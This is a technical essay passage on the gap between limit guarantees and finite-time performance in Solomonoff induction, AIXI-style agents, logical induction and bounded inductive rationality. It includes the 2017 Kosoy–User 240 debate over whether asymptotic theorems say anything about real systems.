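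An asymptotically optimal agent must walk into some traps. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step next to a closed door. Opening the door brings a reward of 1 per step forever in the treasure environment, and 0 forever in the fatal environment. If there is a positive chance that the agent never opens the door in the treasure environment, it is not asymptotically optimal there, because its value would stay about 1/2 below the optimum. So it must open the door with probability 1 in the treasure environment. Its experience is the same in both environments until it opens the door, so it must also open the door with probability 1 in the fatal one.

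This holds even if the agent considers the fatal environment a million times more probable. AIXI with those beliefs would leave the door shut and keep its 1/2, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The thesis concludes, in a formulation it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Asymptotic optimality is therefore an unreliable test of good behaviour, since an agent that has died can meet it when a prudent one does not.

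### Regret in recoverable environments

The two-door argument depends on permanent mistakes, so one remedy is to assume that no mistake is permanent. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if past mistakes eventually stop mattering. Their definition compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy with one that follows the best policy from the start. The difference between their expected future rewards must approach 0 as t grows.

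An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any recoverable environment, provided that the discount stays above 0 and never rises, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so under these conditions it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

Recoverability is a strong assumption when the horizon is bounded. Suppose that undoing a mistake always takes ten unrewarded steps. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, those ten steps account for 65% of the discounted future, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. The difference in value between making the mistake and avoiding it therefore doesn't approach 0, so the environment is not recoverable. With a growing horizon, ten steps become negligible and the environment is recoverable.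 But the theorem about Inq requires a bounded horizon, so it yields sublinear regret only in environments where recovery keeps getting easier.

Sublinear regret is still a limit guarantee. The proof bounds the regret after m steps by

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H_m(ε) is the effective horizon at step m, and t₀ is a step after which the agent's expected shortfall in future reward stays below ε. The theorem shows that t₀ exists and does not say how large it is. If t₀ were 10^100, the agent could earn nothing for that long. A rate of convergence for the shortfall would turn the formula into a bound that holds at finite times.

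### Finite-time bounds for smaller classes

Bounds with actual numbers exist for Markov decision processes, or MDPs, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a regret bound by Peter Auer and colleagues of the order of

d · S · √(A · t)

after t steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and the diameter d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. A trap makes the diameter infinite, and the bound then says nothing. With 50 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100, the formula gives 10,000√t, leaving out constants and logarithms. Regret can never exceed t, so the bound excludes nothing during the first 100 million steps.

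A plain Bayesian agent can also be asymptotically optimal in a narrower class of environments. Hutter proved that such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its mixture contains only finite MDPs in which it can always return to every state, and if its horizon grows. Under these conditions, a dogmatic prior cannot permanently keep the agent from performing well.

Another option is to allow any kind of environment but only finitely many of them. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, studied an agent that knows the true environment is one of N deterministic ones. The agent picks the environment with the highest achievable future reward among those that still fit its experience, and follows the best policy for that environment until its experience contradicts it.

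If no contradiction ever comes, the agent receives everything the chosen environment promised, which is at least as much as it could get in the true one. A contradiction removes an environment for good, so there are fewer than N of them, and the agent can do badly only during a limited number of steps before each. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the agent's future reward is more than ε below the best achievable on at most

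N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. Here ε is on a scale where the maximum future reward is 1/(1 − γ). With 1,000 environments, γ = 0.99 and ε equal to 1% of the maximum, the bound is about 460,000 steps.

This bound grows in proportion to N, whereas a predictor's total log loss over N equally weighted hypotheses grows only like log₂ N. The difference is unavoidable, as the keypad example shows. The keypad is a class of a million environments, and if every code is equally likely, any agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average. The class of all environments with descriptions of up to 100 bits could contain about 10^30 members, so the bound would be useless for that class.

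Like the limit guarantees, the finite bound does not account for traps. In the two-door example, the optimistic agent opens a door at random or by some fixed rule. If it opens the wrong one, it earns nothing from then on but still satisfies the bound. This is because the bound compares the agent's reward only with the best it can still achieve, and ignores what it has already lost.

For random environments, Sunehag and Hutter proved only a limit result, with no bound on how long the agent takes to become near-optimal. Random observations seldom rule out an environment completely, so their agent drops an environment once the history's probability under it falls below z times its probability under the best-fitting environment. If the agent starts with N environments, then with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1), its future reward eventually comes within any given ε of the best achievable and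 stays there. For 1,000 environments and z = 0.00001, this probability is at least 99%.

### How recent papers describe AIXI

Two recent papers summarize AIXI's guarantees in terms that are partly more optimistic than the theorems. Genewein and colleagues state the average guarantee correctly, but they also write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "automatically", and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. AIXI does make the best trade-off according to its own beliefs. However, the certainty it reaches is about the consequences of its own policy, and Orseau's theorem shows that it can stop exploring while still ignorant of what the other button does. With a dogmatic prior, it may never start exploring.

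The same paper reports that theorists often consider the choice of universal computer irrelevant in the limit, but acknowledges that it may matter in practice. The claim about the limit is right for the convergence of Solomonoff's predictions on computable sources but wrong for AIXI, because 10 bits can be enough to make the agent follow a bad policy forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge along the history that its own policy produces, but does not claim that the agent's rewards approach the best achievable. The paper calls the convergence of predictions "very fast", citing Solomonoff-type bounds, which do not determine when the errors occur.

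The paper also identifies a case in which even the predictions may fail. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI agent lies outside the class that AIXI considers, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The paper constructs a larger class that includes such agents, and proves that Bayesian agents using it learn to predict one another. Their behaviour then approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Further conditions are needed to guarantee that those beliefs are right about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

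## Learning each pattern at its own unknown time: logical induction

A logical inductor has an easier task than AIXI in one respect, because it only sets prices and never acts. Its difficulty is that it may have to price a sentence long before anyone can prove or refute it, whereas Solomonoff's predictor sees each bit right after predicting it.

### What "timely" promises

Write P_n(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day n. The best-known guarantee of logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, is in full:

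For every efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and every ε > 0, there is a day N such that P_n(φ_n) ≥ 1 − ε for every n ≥ N.

The program that writes out the sequence has the same kind of time limit as a trader. A matching theorem covers sequences of refutable sentences, for which P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

"Timely" means that the price of the nth theorem has to be right by day n, no matter when its proof arrives. Suppose the deductive process announces φ_n on day 2^n. If N is 100 or less, the price of φ₁₀₀ is close to $1 on day 100, although the proof comes only on day 2^100. Without this requirement the task would be trivial, because a reasoner could price every sentence at $0 until its proof appears and at $1 afterwards. Each theorem's price would eventually reach $1, but the price of φ_n on day n would be $0 if its proof came after day n.

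The proof of the theorem uses a patient trader. It waits for a day n on which φ_n costs less than 1 − ε, buys one share, waits for the proof, collects $1 and starts again. It never has more than $1 at risk, and each round earns at least ε. If the price fell below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would have no limit, which the definition of a logical inductor forbids. (The full proof makes the trader buy gradually as the price falls, because orders must vary continuously with prices.)

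This argument doesn't depend on how long each wait is. A trader exploits the market whether it completes one round a day or one round per billion years. The theorem therefore holds however slow the proofs are, and for the same reason it doesn't determine when the learning happens.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice, but the result depends little on it. If a program can write out the whole sequence efficiently, it can also write out the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences separately, so the inductor eventually learns to price two new theorems correctly each day. The same holds for n² theorems by day n, or any other polynomial number. A further theorem, persistence of knowledge, shows that for large n the price of φ_n stays close to $1 from day n onward.

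Garrabrant and colleagues state that their definition of "timely" places no requirement on how large N gets as ε shrinks. N can also differ between sequences, and for the algorithm in their paper no single N works for all of them, so provability induction is pointwise rather than uniform. On any given day this algorithm assigns a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so for any day N there is a theorem θ whose price that day is 0. Take the sequence that consists of "1+1=2" on every day except day N, when it is θ. This sequence is efficiently computable, because a program needs only N and θ written into it to produce the sequence, and the error on day N is 1.

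A "day" is also a step of the deductive process, not a unit of computing time. Calculating the prices for day n may take far longer than n steps, and perhaps longer than proving φ_n outright, in which case a correct price would be no great achievement. But the theorem also covers sequences whose proofs take longer than the price calculation, however slow it is, and for those the inductor does anticipate the proofs.

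Some of the paper's other guarantees are weaker than convergence. One concerns bias, the difference between the average price of the sentences so far and the fraction of them that are true. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in a block are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π too remote to calculate. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But the latest complete block always makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so at least 90% of them are true after a true block and at most 10% are true after a false one. So the size of the bias is at least 0.4 at the end of every block, even though the prices are reasonable. Here the theorem guarantees only that the bias keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. If the fraction of true sentences converges, the theorem does guarantee that the bias converges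 to 0.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The existence proof constructs a logical inductor, and the details of the construction determine which finite-time statements can be derived from it. It begins with a list of all efficient traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs an entry's program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does not trade that day. The list therefore contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

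Trader number k joins the market on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down the orders of a copy with budget b so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars under any assignment of true and false that is still consistent with the announced theorems. A copy that has lost its whole budget stops trading for good. The pool then adds up the orders of all the copies, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by the weight

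2^−(k+b)

There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day the very large ones don't restrict a trader, so the sum reduces to a finite calculation.

The algorithm now has to find prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. Suppose the pool trades shares in only one sentence, and at price p it orders 3 − 4p shares. At 50 cents it buys one share, and at $1 it sells one. At 75 cents it does not trade, so the algorithm sets the price at 75 cents. If the pool instead orders 3 − 2p shares, it buys at every possible price. The algorithm then sets the price at $1, where a buyer can't gain because a share never pays more than $1.

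With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with a rule that adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares ordered, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whichever sentences turn out to be true. These prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches the sets of rational prices until it finds one at which the pool can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below $1.

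This shows that no efficient trader exploits the market. Suppose trader k did. Its losses would be limited, so one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it, and that copy would also make unlimited profits. After weighting, all the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the pool would make unlimited profits. This is impossible because the pool's total gain is below $1.

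### What the paper says about speed

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss running time and convergence rates in one short section. They explain that they chose their definitions to make the results clear, not to make the algorithm efficient, and that many questions about speed remain open. The running time of their own algorithm depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the rational prices, so it has no single value. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between the time needed to calculate the prices for day n and the number of days the prices take to approach their limits, and they suggest measuring it as a research problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also noted that the theory lacks effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

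The section does prove one negative result. Suppose that a program could calculate a function f with the following property. For every theorem φ and every ε > 0, the price of φ is above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε). Nothing is required of f when φ is not a theorem. Then the following procedure would decide whether any given sentence φ is provable. It runs two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
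2. Look for a whole number b and a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If they turn up, answer "not provable".

If φ is a theorem, the proof search succeeds, and the property of f ensures that the price search never does. If φ is not a theorem, the proof search never succeeds, but the price search does. This is because logical inductors have another property, called non-dogmatism, which guarantees that the price of a sentence with no proof approaches a limit below $1. For a large enough b, the price therefore stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on. So one of the two searches always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate f.

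The argument depends on non-dogmatism. A market that prices every sentence at $1 until someone refutes it prices every theorem correctly from day 1, so f can be 0 for all of them. The same rule gives the market false confidence in everything else.

### A proof that covers other methods too

A participant in the 2017 online discussion of the paper gave a different argument, which applies to more methods but assumes more about the rate. Every sentence's price has a limit, since otherwise a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limit is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day from which the price of φ stays within ε of its limit.

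1. For any sentence φ, calculate such a day for ε = 1/4, and then calculate the price of φ on that day.
2. Put φ in a set S if the price is above 50 cents, and leave it out otherwise.
3. A provable sentence has a price of at least 75 cents on that day, so it is in S. A refutable sentence has a price of at most 25 cents, so it is not in S. Sentences that are neither provable nor refutable may be in S or not.

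A program can therefore decide which sentences are in S, and S contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. No such set exists. The proof uses a standard self-reference construction to build a sentence δ that is true exactly when the program for S answers "no" about δ.

4. If the program answers "yes" about δ, then δ is in S. Peano arithmetic can prove what a halting program answers by following the run step by step, so it refutes δ. But S contains no refutable sentence.
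5. If the program answers "no" about δ, then δ is not in S. Peano arithmetic proves that the answer is "no", so it proves δ. But S contains every provable sentence.

Both cases are impossible, so no program can calculate the rate. The proof doesn't depend on traders or markets, so it applies to any method that computes a price for every sentence each day, as long as the prices approach 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones. No algorithm can compute the timetable for Solomonoff's predictor either.

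Prices can be timely without having a computable rate of convergence because timeliness is measured against a particular list of theorems. An efficient program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic by going through every possible proof, but each theorem appears on the list only once the program has found its proof, so the price does not anticipate the proof. Anticipating proofs requires a program that produces theorems faster than it could prove them, and no such program produces every theorem.

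### Traders with the answers written in

Logical induction cannot give a uniform guarantee that for every ε > 0 there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. A defender of the paper explained in the discussion that this is because a trader's program can contain facts that are hard to compute.

Three consecutive digits of π, at a position far beyond what the market can calculate, have 1,000 possible values. If the market has no reason to favour any of them, it prices each at about a tenth of a cent, including the true one. A trader that happens to have the true digits written into its program can spend $1 on the sentence stating them and receive $1,000 when it is proved. With six digits, it would receive about $1 million. There are always more remote digits, so this can happen after any given day. The effect is even more extreme in the algorithm itself, because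 on every day it prices some theorems at zero.

Such a trader does not exploit the market, because it profits only once from each fact written into its program, and a finite program can contain only finitely many facts. To keep profiting, it would need a method for producing new facts, which is a pattern the market can learn. The defender concluded that not every trader's profit should count as a mistake by the market, because a market that left no trader any profit would have to price correctly, in advance, everything the deductive process will ever output.

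Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper on a related kind of forecaster, replied that ordinary Bayesian inference has no uniform rate either. IAFF User 240 accepted that uniform results were unattainable but called this "a failure of the framework". The paper proposed the notions of efficient traders and unexploitable prices as well as proving theorems about them, so a critic may ask whether they are the right notions.

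### A cap on what each trader can win

The same defender noted that the algorithm does satisfy another kind of finite bound, which limits how much each trader can win based on the trader's starting weight. The paper does not state this bound, but it follows from the construction.

Each copy of a trader starts with its budget, and after weighting, all the budgets together come to $2. The pool gains less than $1 over all time, so its total wealth stays below $3. No copy's wealth can fall below 0, so no single copy can ever hold more than the whole pool does. For the copy of trader k with budget b, this means

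2^−(k+b) · wealth < 3, or wealth < 3 · 2^(k+b)

Trader 19 has a starting weight of 2^−20 and a budget of $1, so its wealth can never reach 3 · 2^20, or $3,145,728. Suppose it always stakes all its money on a theorem priced at 50 cents, so that each win doubles its wealth. After 21 wins it has $2,097,152, and a 22nd would take it over the limit, to $4,194,304. The market can therefore underprice theorems in this way against this trader at most 21 times. (A rougher calculation gives 20, the number of doublings that turn a weighted stake of 2^−20 dollars into $1.) If the theorems are priced at 90 cents, each win multiplies the trader's wealth by only 1/0.9, and the limit allows 142 wins.

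The cap on winnings doesn't limit how late mispricing can occur, and late feedback makes this a bigger limitation than it was for Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose again that the proof of φ_n arrives on day 2^n. The trader stakes everything on φ₂₀ on day 20 and gets its money back on day 1,048,576. Until then it can't bet, so the market could misprice every theorem from φ₂₁ to φ₁,₀₄₈,₅₇₅ without adding to this trader's winnings. The trader then stakes everything on that day's theorem, whose proof arrives on day 2^1,048,576. Solomonoff's bound limits the number of large errors because each error counts toward the bound immediately. The cap limits only the number of bets that the trader places and collects, and the number of mispriced theorems can be far larger.

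The cap also covers only what a trader wins after it joins the pool. Trader k has no influence on prices before day k, and the argument doesn't limit what it could have earned by then. The cap is therefore compatible with the trader that knows remote digits of π, because that trader either makes its profit before it joins the pool or has a weight small enough to allow the profit.

The size of the cap depends heavily on the order of the list, because in the published construction a trader's weight falls with its position rather than with the length of its program. If the list runs from shorter to longer programs, a typical 20-bit program is at around position one million or later, since there are about a million programs of that length. Its weight is then about 2^−1,000,000, the cap is about a million doublings, and the trader joins only on about day one million. For a 100-bit program, the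 position, the number of doublings and the starting day are all around 10^30.

Both the defender and Kosoy suggested choosing the weights by complexity instead, such as 2^−length, as in Solomonoff's mixture. The proof still works because it requires only that the weighted budgets have a finite total. A trader with a 100-bit program and a $1 budget could then double its money at most 102 times. One must still choose when each trader joins. If every trader of up to n bits were admitted on day n, the algorithm would have to run about 10^30 programs on day 100. This is an example of the trade-off between running time and convergence that Garrabrant and colleagues left open.

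The discussion also considered an algorithm that stops admitting traders after some number K. Its prices up to day K do not change, because later traders would not have joined by then. But it is no longer a logical inductor, since one of the omitted traders may be able to exploit it. IAFF User 240 took this to show that the infinite list does not affect performance at finite times. Kosoy replied that the guarantees for the first K traders still hold. One suitable trader is enough for the market to learn a given sequence of theorems to a given tolerance, so a truncated market still learns every pattern whose trader is on the shortened list. The order of the list determines whether those patterns are useful, and the definition of a logical inductor does not restrict that order.

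### Bounded successors

Later work has mostly kept the original definition or changed the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still uses that definition to introduce logical induction. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) studies traders in a more ordinary market. For every computable trader, it constructs a computable series of prices that moves against each position the trader takes. It also points out that a strategy whose wealth grows without limit over an infinite record need not show a profit by any chosen day.

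*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), the most developed successor to logical induction, concerns decisions. In every round, an agent faces a new set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which it estimates in advance. For example, in round t it might choose between a known payment and a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. If it can't predict such digits, it should learn to choose the digit exactly when the known payment is below 1/2.

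In place of traders, the theory has hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests must grow without limit.

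The agent may therefore ignore an attractive promise forever only if the hypothesis keeps breaking its promises. Both conditions concern the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only there. They argue that there can be no theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computation on any given problem.

Their construction nevertheless gives a bound that holds after every round. The hypotheses bid in an auction, each offering the reward it promises or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and keeps the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that none stays shut out forever. The agent's total overestimate never exceeds the total allowance paid so far. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The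 allowances add up to about 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most 0.000024 per round on average.

The agent's willingness to try new hypotheses has no such bound, and a small allowance delays those trials. If hypothesis 10 has never won an auction, its allowance adds up to enough for a bid of 1 only after about 1.5 × 10^43 rounds, though it may win earlier with a lower bid. A larger allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the paper's conditions. Hypothesis 10 can then bid 1 after about 2,600 rounds, but the limit on overestimation over a million rounds rises from 24 to about 3,300, or 0.0033 per round. Increasing the allowance therefore permits earlier tests but also less accurate estimates, and a designer can calculate both effects in advance.

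The computing time required is also much clearer than for logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, up to a constant factor, then an agent that covers them all needs more time by a factor that must grow without bound but can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that some extra time is unavoidable. If the agent ran within the same limit, a hypothesis could predict its choice, always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

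They do not use sublinear regret as their standard because some of their problems make it impossible. In one, a safe option pays 1/2, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it chooses the risky one. Whichever option a deterministic agent chooses, the other would have paid 1/2 more, so its regret grows by 1/2 every round. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 1/2 is always correct. An agent that can randomize independently of the environment can achieve sublinear regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require randomizing. For agents of this general kind, *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) proves an explicit bound on an agent's loss after a finite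 number of rounds, relative to a fixed alternative, and verifies it in the proof-checking language Lean.

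## The argument that limit theorems tell us nothing about real systems

The cap on each trader's winnings belongs to one particular algorithm. The definition of a logical inductor contains no such number, and the definition was the main target of the 2017 online discussion. IAFF User 240 argued there that knowing something to be a logical inductor tells you nothing about its performance over any finite time. The same complaint applies to the limit theorems about prediction and action. Set out as premises, it runs:

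1. Every system that anyone uses runs for a finite time.
2. A limit guarantee is consistent with any behaviour up to any finite time.
3. No computable rate of convergence closes the gap.
4. A guarantee that is consistent with all finite behaviour gives no reason to expect good finite behaviour.

If all four are true, a limit guarantee gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a system in use. The first three show at most that good finite behaviour does not follow logically from the guarantee. The stronger conclusion, that the guarantee gives no reason to expect such behaviour, depends on the fourth, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

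### Newton's method and a list of fractions

User 240 illustrated the complaint with two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve at the current guess to choose the next one. The other method goes through all the fractions in an arbitrary order, testing one per step and keeping the best so far. Both converge on suitable functions, the second because some fraction lies as close to the answer as one likes.

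Newton's method can approximate the square root of 2 by solving x² − 2 = 0. Starting from 1, it gives 3/2, 17/12, 577/408 and then 665857/470832, which is off by less than two trillionths. A search that tests the positive fractions in order of the sum of numerator and denominator reaches the last fraction after about 650 billion tests, and no earlier fraction is as close. A less favourable order could postpone every fraction between 1 and 2 until after test 10^100, and the search would still converge.

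User 240 said the list of fractions was "just trolling you", because it meets the technical standard but misses the point of having one. The essay that started the discussion had similarly compared the logical induction algorithm to a program that writes out every possible string of characters in arbitrary order.

The main reply came from Kosoy, who was more interested in forecasting than in formal logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the market method to sequences that are only partly regular. For example, every second bit might repeat the bit before it while the other bits follow no pattern. Kosoy proved that, for any countable list of such partial patterns, the forecasts come to match whichever of them hold. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence either, and User 240 thought the objection applied to it too.

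Kosoy saw two differences between such a market and the list of fractions. The list obviously converges, whereas proving that a market can resist every trader took real work. The list is also contrived in a way that the market is not, though Kosoy admitted that this judgement is subjective. Only the second difference matters for finite performance. The difficulty of a proof affects its value as mathematics, but a very hard theorem can still establish very slow convergence.

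### Finite lifetimes

Nobody in the discussion denied the first premise, that real systems stop. The best objection is that this proves little, because a finite run can be long compared with the task. For example, a thousand tosses are usually enough to estimate a coin's bias to within about three percentage points.

Geyer raises a different difficulty, that some data sets cannot grow. Someone studying Minnesota's school districts already has all of them, and Geyer asks how their number is supposed to go to infinity. In Geyer's view, whether more data of the same type will arrive later has no bearing on whether today's analysis is valid.

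This argument applies to all three models, but most strongly to logical induction. Solomonoff's predictor receives one bit at a time, and a practical predictor could feasibly run for a trillion bits. An agent like AIXI could also run for a trillion steps, but its discount gives almost no weight to the late steps that a limit guarantee describes. Each "day" of the published logical induction algorithm includes a brute-force search for prices, so a machine might never complete enough days for a guarantee about what happens "eventually" to matter.

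Solomonoff induction and AIXI face a further gap because neither is computable. Any real system can at best approximate them, and a theorem about the ideal may not hold for the approximation even in the limit. In a 2026 discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, a researcher who works with the AIXI framework accepted that statements about AIXI will "only hold asymptotically for real systems (at best)", and therefore hoped to transfer only the more robust guarantees. The framework had led the researcher to think less about alignment (giving a system the right aims) and more about control (limiting the harm it can do whatever its aims are).

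### Any beginning is allowed

For logical inductors, the second premise is a theorem. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero, including the price of "1+1=2".

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered market. A second trader can store the altered prices for day 23 in its program, make no trades through day 23, and then place the same orders the first trader would have placed. Skipping those days changes its total by a fixed, finite amount, so its profit is still unlimited and its risk still limited. It therefore exploits the original market. The same argument works if the prices on the first 10^100 days are altered.

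Asymptotic optimality allows the same freedom, as the agent that idles for 10^100 steps showed. So the premise holds for logical induction and for the limit guarantees about agents. (AIXI's guarantee of the highest average reward under its own weights is not a limit guarantee, so the premise misses it. That guarantee has a different weakness, since with a dogmatic prior it is compatible with following a bad policy from the first step.)

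The premise fails for Solomonoff's predictor with a fixed universal computer. The bound on its errors applies from the first bit, so a finite record can contradict it. Suppose a 1,000-bit program for that computer prints the first million bits of a sequence. Over those bits, Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. A predictor that does so 1,001 times is therefore not Solomonoff's predictor for that computer.

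A critic can still object that the choice of universal computer is left open. If we know only that a predictor is Solomonoff's for some universal computer, its early predictions could be nearly anything, because a strange enough computer can delay learning for as long as one likes. But this objection is about the unspecified computer rather than about limits.

Defenders of logical induction can give a similar answer. The definition allows "any behaviour up to any finite time", but the algorithm determines every price from day 1 once someone has chosen its lists of traders and prices. Kosoy stated a version of the cap on winnings that holds on every day. If a trader has never risked more than a given amount by day m, its winnings by day m stay below a limit that depends on that amount and on the trader's starting weight. User 240 objected only that the definition, which the theorems are about,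 does not require such a cap.

### Stopping the list of traders

User 240's most striking argument concerns a version of the algorithm that stops admitting traders after number 3↑↑↑3. In Knuth's arrow notation, this is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion threes. The shortened version may not be a logical inductor, so every theorem that relies on the definition no longer applies. Yet an engineer who switched from the original to the shortened version would see no difference in the output during any human lifetime.

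Kosoy replied that the truncated market keeps its guarantee for the traders it includes. User 240 answered that the theorems describe infinitely many properties and the truncated market keeps finitely many, so in a sense it loses almost all of them. Finding out which ones it keeps requires more theoretical work.

Kosoy has the stronger argument. The claim that no efficient trader exploits the market is made up of separate claims, one about each trader, and cutting the list removes only the claims about traders that would not have joined for an unimaginably long time. The same is true of Solomonoff induction. If we cut a Bayesian mixture down to finitely many sources without changing their weights, each remaining source keeps its full error bound, because the bound depends only on that source's weight. The theorem about Thompson sampling also holds for any countable class of environments,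 including a finite one.

However, the truncated definition of a logical inductor is still a limit guarantee. "Trader 19 never makes an unlimited profit" is just as compatible with 10^100 bad days as the full definition was. The truncation argument shows only that the infinite length of the list of traders makes no difference at finite times. To show that the claims about the early traders are empty, the critic has to rely on the fact that any finite number of days can be changed without breaking the guarantee.

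The argument does draw attention to the order of the list. User 240 compared logical induction with structural risk minimization, a method that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik described for deciding how complex a model to fit. For example, a curve fitted to some data could be a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic and so on. A higher degree always fits the observed points at least as well, but may do so by fitting noise. The method therefore adds to the observed error a penalty that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the sample grows, and chooses the class with the lowest total. Any order of the classes would work in the limit, since each has some finite position, but with a realistic sample the method is useful because the order runs from simple to complex.

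Kosoy denied that this order is special. One can take any list of hypotheses and let the nth class consist of the first n hypotheses. The method still works, but it is slow if the best hypothesis comes late. Putting low-degree polynomials first is useful because we expect most real-world functions to be fairly smooth. Likewise, one can put traders with short programs first because we expect simple patterns to matter more. User 240 replied that in Vapnik's method the advantage of simplicity appears in the error formula itself.

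A standard inequality shows what each of them has right. Suppose that a learner chooses among N rules after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 95%, the true error rate of every rule lies within

√(ln(40N) / (2n))

of its observed error rate. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this margin is about 0.07. With 2^1000 rules it is 0.59, which is useless, and the learner needs about 66,000 examples to bring it back to 0.07. As Kosoy argued, the formula doesn't care which rules come first. But once someone has chosen an order, it gives a number for every class and every sample size. The definition of a logical inductor gives no number for any order, so a good order cannot repair the definition by itself. It can improve an algorithm that has a cap on winnings, since the cap depends on each trader's weight.

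### No timetable

The third premise, that no computable rate closes the gap, is provably true of logical induction, and no program can calculate a rate for Solomonoff's predictor either. But Solomonoff's predictor has a bound on its total error, which closes part of the gap without a rate.

AIXI need not approach the best achievable reward at all, so in general it has no convergence to time. Other agents, such as Inq, do approach it, but no program can calculate a safe date for them from the length of an environment's description. The proof resembles the one for predictors:

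1. Suppose that a program could calculate a step g(k) after which the agent's expected shortfall stays below 1/4 in every environment with a description of at most k bits. Any later step would also be safe, so we can assume that g(k) is at least k.
2. Consider an environment where the left button always pays 1/2, while the right button pays 0 until step g(k) and 1 from then on. Describing it takes only the program for g and the number k, so for large k the description is shorter than k bits.
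3. Until step g(k), the agent's experience is the same as in an environment where the right button never pays. To do well there, it must by now press the right button very rarely.
4. Just after step g(k), the agent therefore still gets about 1/2 per step when it could get 1. Its shortfall is close to 1/2, which contradicts the assumption.

Kosoy answered complaints about missing rates by arguing that slow learning of some patterns is unavoidable. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until a very late step, no method can tell them apart before then. Human brains have this limitation too, because people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one.

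Kosoy's argument shows that some patterns must take a long time to learn. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers another equally general method, because that method can't guarantee when it will learn them either. But the argument doesn't justify every delay. In the published algorithm, even a trader with a short program may join the market very late because of its place on an arbitrary list, not because competing hypotheses make the same predictions until then. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a logical inductor learns simple patterns quickly.

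The lack of a computable rate also does not show that errors stay large. The late errors that rule out such a rate for a general predictor can be as small as one in a trillion. Logical induction has no comparable estimate, which worried the participant who had proved that no method of this kind has a computable rate. Nobody can know when a price has come close to its limit, so this participant wanted another reason to trust prices before then.

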